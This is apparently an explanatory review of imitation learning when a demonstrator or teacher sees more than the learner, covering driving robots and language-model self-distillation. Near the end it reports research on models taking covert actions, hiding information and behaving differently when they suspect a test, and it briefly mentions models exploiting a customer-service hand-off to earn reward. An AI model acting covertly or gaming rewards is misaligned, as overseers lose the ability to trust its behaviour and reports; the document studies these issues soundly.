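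*Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that A2D needs a demonstrator that training can modify, and that it trains the demonstrator from scratch together with the learner. Nguyen and colleagues consider joint training impractical for large driving simulations because programs such as PDM-Lite consist of hand-written rules. Song and colleagues instead copy a demonstrator that practised with motor noise, which they describe as a lighter alternative because it adjusts the demonstrator only once.

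### A representation that both can recover

RAIL, published by Mammadov and colleagues in November 2026, limits the information that reaches the demonstrator's policy. It uses two encoders, which turn the demonstrator's and the learner's observations into lists of numbers. Training repeats three steps:

1. The demonstrator acts, and the system stores both observations of every moment.
2. With the policy fixed, the encoders learn to give similar numbers for the two views of the same moment, and different numbers for different moments.
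3. With the encoders fixed, the policy trains on reward, using the demonstrator's encoder.

Afterwards the learner runs the same policy with its own encoder, so there is no separate imitation stage. The main loss in step 2 is

−log [exp(z_D · z_L / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_D · z_L,j / τ)]

Here z_D and z_L are the encoded views of one moment, the sum runs over the learner's views of all moments in the batch, and τ sets how strongly the loss penalises near matches. A detail that only the demonstrator perceives can't improve the match, because z_L doesn't contain it. One additional loss pulls matching pairs closer, and another keeps encoder updates from abruptly changing the policy's actions.

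Mammadov and colleagues tested RAIL in four simulated worlds. In the first, Corners, only the demonstrator knows which corner of a grid is the target. The second is the obstacle grid from the first section. In the third, the learner has to find boxes in a room from camera images, and in the fourth, it controls a running robot but sees only the right half of each image. The table shows the learners' success rates and, for the running robot, their reward.

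| | Corners | Obstacle grid | Boxes | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% | −268 |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% | −484 |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% | 721 |
| Reward only | 100% | 100% | 78% | 1,824 |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2,510 |

SITT (Student-Informed Teacher Training, 2025) and *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) also train demonstrator and learner together. SITT penalises the demonstrator for actions the learner can't match, and its results depend on how heavy the penalty is. The running robot's demonstrator earned 963 with SITT, while one trained without the penalty earned 2,187. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* leaves the demonstrator as it is and adds an imitation term to the learner's reward training, but this method never succeeded in the obstacle grid.

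Two checks support the explanation that private information causes these failures. Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners equivalent information, and all four older imitation methods came close to their demonstrators. They also trained a network to guess the target corner from RAIL's encoding of the demonstrator's view, and it was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as chance. Keeping the encoders fixed in step 3 was essential. When reward training could change them, the learner's success rate in the obstacle grid fell to 18%, although the demonstrator still succeeded 99% of the time.

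Of the four tasks, the obstacle grid is the closest to a safety test, because hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. The learner has to turn and look to succeed there, and so does RAIL's demonstrator, because its policy receives only the shared information. But each figure comes from 500 attempts, and even 500 successes would be compatible with a crash rate of about 0.6%. Learning from reward alone also solved both grids, so RAIL outperformed it only in the tasks with images.

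RAIL has no formal guarantee, and it needs paired observations of the same moments, which a simulator can easily provide. Its shared representation is meant to contain only what both sides perceive, so training would tend to remove not only the demonstrator's private information but also the robot's gas reading, which matters in the gas-filled corridor.

Engineers can estimate in advance how much of a demonstrator's behaviour a learner could reproduce. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which deals with programs that choose what to measure next, groups situations that look similar to the learner and checks how often the demonstrator took the same action in them. This gives an upper limit on how often the learner can match the demonstrator, whatever network it uses. A high limit does not show that the learner will be safe, since at the blind corner the limit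 is 95% and the learner reaches it by never braking.

### Restricting the demonstrator or adding a sensor

Adding sensors to the learner also reduces the mismatch. With cameras all around the car, the final LEAD model scored 43 on Longest6 v2. Adding either a laser scanner (lidar) or radar raised this to 52, and adding both raised it to 54. These gains are about as large as the gain from restricting the demonstrator, although Nguyen and colleagues measured them with a newer model and more data. Radar measures the speed of other vehicles directly, so it supplies some of the precise information that had made PDM-Lite's narrow margins safe. With both extra sensors, however, narrowing the cameras' view from 360° to 140° left the score about the same, at 57.

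At the blind corner, a sensor is better than caution only if it catches enough hazards. With a perfect hazard detector, the learner can copy the informed demonstrator exactly, and its expected loss per corner is 0.05, compared with 1.00 for always braking. If the detector never raises a false alarm but misses one hazard in five, a car that brakes only when the detector responds has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 from braking and 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.00 from crashes. The total of 1.04 is slightly worse than braking at every corner. The detector has to catch more than about 81% of hazards before the car should rely on it, and at 95% the expected loss falls to about 0.30.

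A restricted demonstrator can't show how to respond to a hazard it no longer perceives. If LEAD ignores a pedestrian behind the car, its recordings contain no response to that pedestrian. A learner without a rear camera couldn't have used that response, so leaving it out does no harm. But if engineers add a rear camera later, they need new demonstrations from a program that perceives what the camera shows, because the demonstrator in the old recordings ignores everyone behind the car and the learner could copy that.

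Engineers can still use the full information to test the restricted program. The program chooses the actions while the simulator counts near misses with road users that the program ignored. If many of these near misses happened near parked trucks, the engineers would know that the program needs another rule for caution there.

### Restricting people

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach works with human demonstrators. Software can't delete a pedestrian from a driver's view of a real street, and covering part of the windscreen would be dangerous. A more practical way with robots is to have the person steer from another room, seeing only the robot's camera images. The operator then can't react to a sound in the corridor or a person behind the robot. If a cabinet door blocks the view, the operator has to move the camera to look behind it, so the recording will include the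 check.

Limiting the operator to what the learner can perceive removes only part of the mismatch. The operator may remember that someone left the stove on, or recognise a blurred shape that the learner's network can't identify. If the learner receives smaller or fewer images than the operator saw, some of the mismatch returns. Steering through a camera also makes people clumsier and slower to react, so engineers should use a simulator or harmless stand-ins to collect demonstrations of behaviour near serious hazards.

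Engineers could discard passages from existing recordings in which the driver reacted to something the cameras didn't record. To do this, they need to know what the driver reacted to, and a video without sound can't capture a horn. Discarding every unexplained stop or slowdown would also remove some good examples of caution, such as slowing down because a parked van might hide a child.

Remote operation can also give the demonstrator information that only the learner would otherwise have. For example, an operator's screen can display the robot's gas reading next to the camera picture. An operator who knows what the reading means will turn the robot back when it is high, and the recording will pair the high reading with the right response.

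## Language models that imitate better-informed teachers

Everything a language model perceives is text, so engineers can choose exactly what information a demonstrator receives. Recently they have often given it more than the learner gets. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model serves as both the demonstrator, or teacher, and the learner, so the two are equally skilled and differ only in their prompts. The teacher's prompt includes extra text, such as a worked solution, while the learner's contains only the problem.

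Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review this method for mathematics and describe how a round of training works:

1. The learner writes an answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the solution and the learner's answer. For each position in the answer, it computes the probability of every token that could come next. It writes nothing itself.
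3. The training program measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the teacher's and adjusts the learner to bring them closer. The teacher stays fixed.

Reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for a whole answer, whereas here the learner gets a signal at every token. According to Robert and Qader, the original version did at least as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics while using one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas reinforcement learning used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. As with DAgger, training on the learner's own attempts doesn't give it the information it lacks.

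### Why the loss can't reach zero

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the text version of the imitation gap. Let z be the problem and the answer so far, which the learner sees, and let r be the text hidden from the learner. The teacher assigns probability q(a | z, r) to the next token a, and the learner assigns it p(a | z). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), averaged over the hidden texts that could go with z.

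Let q̄ be the teacher's average probabilities over those hidden texts. The loss then splits into two parts:

average of KL(q‖p) = average of KL(q‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p)

The second part is zero when p = q̄, so the learner can do no better than match the average, as in robotics. The first part doesn't contain p, so training can't reduce it. It equals the mutual information between the next token and the hidden text, given z, and is zero only if the hidden text makes no difference to the teacher's probabilities.

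Suppose half of the hidden solutions start by factoring and half by substituting. The teacher gives the first word of its hidden solution a probability of 0.9 and the other first word 0.1. The learner can't tell which solution the teacher has, so the best it can do is give each word 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The learner ends up less certain than the teacher, although both methods might solve the problem.

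The result needs two qualifications. First, the training program caps each token's contribution to the loss. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments this cap removed over 90% of the loss's positive part, so the formula describes an idealised version of the training. Second, each problem comes with one particular solution, which the learner needs less as it gets better at mathematics and could work out for itself if it were capable enough. The deaf car, by contrast, could not hear a horn however skilled it became.

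Hossain and colleagues measured how much the solution helps by cutting off the learner's answers at various points and letting the same model continue with different extra texts. The table shows how often the model reached the correct result.

| Extra text | Failed attempts, 1.7 billion parameters | Failed attempts, 4 billion | Correct attempts, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |
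| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| None (the learner) | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Unrelated solution | 32% | 37% | 91% |

The teacher's advantage is 40 percentage points on failed attempts and 4 on correct ones. At the larger size, the 40-point advantage shrinks to 17. These figures measure success rather than the mutual information in the formula, but they suggest that the teacher depends most on text the learner lacks when the attempt has failed. About 70% of the training was on answers that never reached a correct result, mostly because they hit the length limit.

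Their remedy is to have the learner write eight answers to each problem and train only on the shortest correct one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised the average score on three mathematics competitions from 62.6 to 65.8, while ordinary self-distillation reached 62.8. But if none of the eight answers is correct, the learner normally gets no training on that problem. In safety training, the same filter would leave out the hazards the learner handles worst.

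### A perfect teacher from whom the learner gains nothing

A teacher's success is a poor measure of how much it can teach. Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove this with a task in which a correct answer is a string of T digits, either all zeros or all ones. The learner picks each digit by tossing a fair coin, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), which is about 0.2% for ten digits.

The teacher receives the learner's complete attempt as hidden text. It reads the attempt's last digit, B, and recommends B at every position. When the teacher writes its own answer this way, all the digits are B, so it always succeeds.

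At the fourth digit, the learner has its first three digits but not the last one, which was a separate coin toss. B is therefore 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the first three digits were. Averaged over both cases, the teacher recommends each digit half the time, which is how often the learner already picks it. The same holds at every other position, so training doesn't change the learner. It still succeeds 0.2% of the time, compared with 100% for the teacher.

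The learner could have solved the task without B by picking any first digit and repeating it. Plain behaviour cloning on the teacher's own answers would have taught it to do this, because those answers are all zeros or all ones. On-policy training fails here because the teacher gives feedback only on the learner's random strings, where B is unrelated to the digits so far.

Feng and colleagues also say that some of the improvement transfers to the learner if the teacher's recommendations, averaged over the hidden texts, favour tokens that raise the learner's own chance of success. Their method therefore trains the teacher too. On failed attempts, the teacher learns to find correct continuations close to what the learner would write, and on correct attempts it learns not to change the learner's probabilities.

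### Three ways to make the teacher easier to follow

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train teacher and learner together, in a method called π-Distill. Both use the same weights, but only the teacher's prompt contains hints, such as the actions a stronger model took on the same task. The teacher's objective is

reward − β × KL(teacher‖learner)

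The penalty discourages the teacher from behavior to which the learner assigns low probability, much as SITT does in robotics. The learner trains on the teacher's attempts, weighted by their reward. Weighting both objectives equally was the most reliable setting. An 8-billion-parameter learner completed 41.1% of travel-planning tasks, against 37.5% for self-distillation with an added reward and 27.5% for reinforcement learning alone. On airline customer service, which was not in the training, it completed 7.3%, against 14.0% for self-distillation. That test had just 50 tasks, and the results varied widely between runs.

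Another approach limits how much of the hidden text affects the target. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* uses one teacher with the first half of the solution and another with all of it. The learner's target is

log q_target = log q_half + λ(log q_full − log q_half) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the learner follows the half-informed teacher, and at λ = 1 the fully informed one. Suppose only two words are possible, and the probability of the first is 10% with half the solution and 80% with all of it. At λ = 0.6, the target is about 49%.

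This raised the average score on seven tests to 70.3, from 67.9 with the fully informed teacher. At the end of training, there were also fewer cases (18 instead of 23) in which the learner skipped ahead or referred to a reference solution that wasn't in its prompt. In these cases the learner had learned to write as if it had the evidence, which is the problem Ortega and colleagues described for text by well-informed authors.

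Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, try to separate gaps in skill from gaps in information. Their teacher is a larger model, and during training they give the same hints to both models. For each token in the learner's answer, they compute

A = |log(teacher's probability) − log(learner's probability)|

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 80% and the learner gives it 20%, A is 1.39. Both have the hints, so the difference presumably reflects skill. If the learner instead gives it 75%, A is only 0.06, and any advantage the teacher had before probably came from the hints. The learner imitates the teacher strongly where A is large and the teacher gives the token the higher probability. Elsewhere it imitates the teacher more weakly or follows its own probabilities with the hints.

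An 8-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter learner's average score from 39.1 to 51.4 in this way, close to the teacher's own 52.8. To check A, Yu and colleagues left out the 20% of tokens where it was largest, and ordinary distillation lost about half of its improvement after 100 steps. Leaving out a random 20% made little difference. But A can't be used to separate skill from information in pure self-distillation, because teacher and learner start as the same model. With the same hints, their initial probabilities are identical, so A is zero everywhere and the teacher's initial advantage comes entirely from the hidden text.

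The rows below come from different models and tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. In the last row, the baseline is ordinary distillation from the larger model.

| Remedy | Test | Baseline | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on correct answers | Three mathematics competitions, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 | 65.8 |
| Adapting the teacher to the learner's attempts | The same competitions, 1.7 billion | 42.8 | 48.4 |
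| Training teacher and learner together | Travel planning, 8 billion | 37.5 | 41.1 |
| Limiting the influence of the full solution | Seven tests, 7 billion | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Separating skill from information | Eight tests, 1.7 billion | 43.9 | 51.4 |

### What happens to expressions of doubt

These scores measure correct answers and completed tasks, not caution. Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "maybe" before checking a step or trying another approach. A teacher that already has the solution has little reason to do this, just as the demonstrator with a complete map had no reason to turn on the light.

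Robert and Qader explain how this affects the learner. At each token, the teacher's signal is

log [q(a | z, r) / p(a | z)]

which is positive if the hidden text makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If "wait" has a probability of 10% without the solution and 1% with it, the signal is −2.3, even where checking would have helped the learner. They add that nobody has yet tested whether this quantity predicts which hidden texts do the most damage.

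In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used ten such words in its answers to 100 difficult problems. The model used them 182.5 times per answer without help and 8.8 times with the full solution in its prompt. Shorter answers account for part of the drop, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell, from about 14 to 5.

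They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without access to the solution. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on answers written without the solution, and to 20.2% after training on answers written with it. Because every training answer was correct, filtering out wrong answers would not have prevented these drops.

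The two sets of answers differed in length as well as doubt, so this experiment doesn't show that the missing doubt caused the drop. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. It trained each of four models on 800 of that model's own answers, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. All four got worse on the same competition, with the strongest falling from 50% to 30%. The competition has only 30 problems, though, and the other three models lost the equivalent of two to four problems each.

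Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, isolated the effect of showing the teacher the solution. Their 1.7-billion-parameter learner initially averaged 37.2% on three competitions. Imitating a larger model that did not have the solution raised its score to 39.2%. When the larger model had the solution, the learner's score fell to 35.0%, and when the learner imitated a copy of itself that had the solution, its score fell to 30.8%. Four other models that reason at length also got worse with self-distillation, by 0.8 to 5.7 points.

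The trained models used fewer words for checking, backtracking and hedging, even after Kaur and colleagues adjusted for their shorter answers. Performance fell mainly when the models had room for long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did about as well as before or better, so a quick test could miss the problem.

By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that self-distillation improved the same 1.7-billion-parameter model by 3 points, and Feng and colleagues found a 4-point gain. The amount of training alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Hossain and colleagues also saw gains with a larger model after training on 12,800 problems, nearly as many as Kaur and colleagues used. The studies also used different losses and answer lengths. Kaur and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens in training, while answers in Hossain and colleagues' smaller run averaged 859, which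 leaves less room for reconsidering earlier steps. Nobody has tested which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

The choice of loss could particularly affect how often the learner expresses doubt. Feng and colleagues show that reversing the divergence, to KL(p‖q), makes the learner match a geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, which favours tokens that are acceptable under every hidden text. Suppose the teacher gives "factor" 90% and "substitute" 1% when shown one solution, the reverse when shown the other, and "check" 9% in both cases. The ordinary average keeps "check" at 9%, while the rescaled geometric mean raises it to 32%. But this helps only if the teacher still gives "check" appreciable probability. Kim and colleagues used the reversed loss, and the learner's expressions of doubt still declined, probably because a teacher with the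 full solution hardly ever used them.

Choosing different hidden text may be more promising. Robert and Qader argue that hidden text is safe if the learner could reconstruct it when it acts, and they rank the final answer as the riskiest kind. The evidence for that ranking is mixed. In one comparison they cite, a learner scored 59.5 when a larger teacher was given the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher was given no hidden text, and 71.3 when the teacher was given step-by-step hints. But in Kaur and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, the final answer did less harm than the full solution.

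These studies didn't measure how losing the habit of checking affects safety. In mathematics, doubt is useful because a model can go back and correct a mistake. An agent that deletes files may not be able to, so losing the habit could be more serious there. Penaloza and colleagues' customer-service test originally let the model hand a customer over to a person, which might have provided some evidence. They removed this option because models kept exploiting it to earn reward, so the results don't show whether the models still ask for help when they should.

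Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation shortened answers and quickly improved performance in chemistry, where training covered a narrow range of tasks. But it hurt performance in mathematics, where test problems differ more from those in training. If caution follows the same pattern, a model could pass familiar safety tests and still fail to hesitate in a new situation.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

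A human author can create the same mismatch by writing an example answer that includes a fact the model doesn't know. The model is then trained to state the fact confidently, although nothing in the question or its earlier training supports it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on factual questions and varied how many of the questions it could already answer. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered from its existing knowledge. Stopping training early avoided much of this harm.

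The experiment measured wrong answers, which can be interpreted as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowing. Work by Kang and colleagues from the same year supports this interpretation. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions come to resemble the answers its training paired with unfamiliar questions. If those training answers are admissions of ignorance, the model's answers tend to be too. An author can therefore teach caution by writing "I don't know" in response to questions the model can't answer, even if the author can. This requires testing the model first, because the author can't tell from a question alone whether the model knows the answer.

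### A safety policy that stays the same

Hidden text causes no imitation gap if it is the same for every question. There is then only one possible r, so the teacher's average q̄ equals q, and the part of the loss that training can't reduce is zero. The learner can in principle absorb the text into its weights and behave as if it were still in the prompt.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, uses a fixed text in this way. A model receives a request and the relevant parts of a written safety policy, and reasons about how the policy applies before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, selects the good examples. The learner then trains on the requests, reasoning and answers without the policy in its prompt, so it sees the reasons for refusing or helping as well as the decision. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that has the policy. OpenAI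 reported that its o1 model became better at resisting attempts to get around its rules, while refusing fewer harmless requests.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement in ordinary use may be smaller. Neither study measured the imitation loss, so the formula gives a reason to expect a fixed policy to transfer, but it hasn't been shown to explain these results.

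A fixed policy can still depend on facts that change with each request. Suppose a policy allows detailed advice on dangerous drug doses only for clinicians, and the teacher's prompt includes a verified profile of the user that the learner won't have. If 5% of the people asking are clinicians and their requests look like everyone else's, the learner's best imitation is to give the advice to a random 5% of them. The blind corner example has the same problem. Engineers can avoid it by removing the profile from the teacher's prompt, so that the teacher has to ask about the user's role or answer safely without knowing it. They can also give the deployed model the profile.
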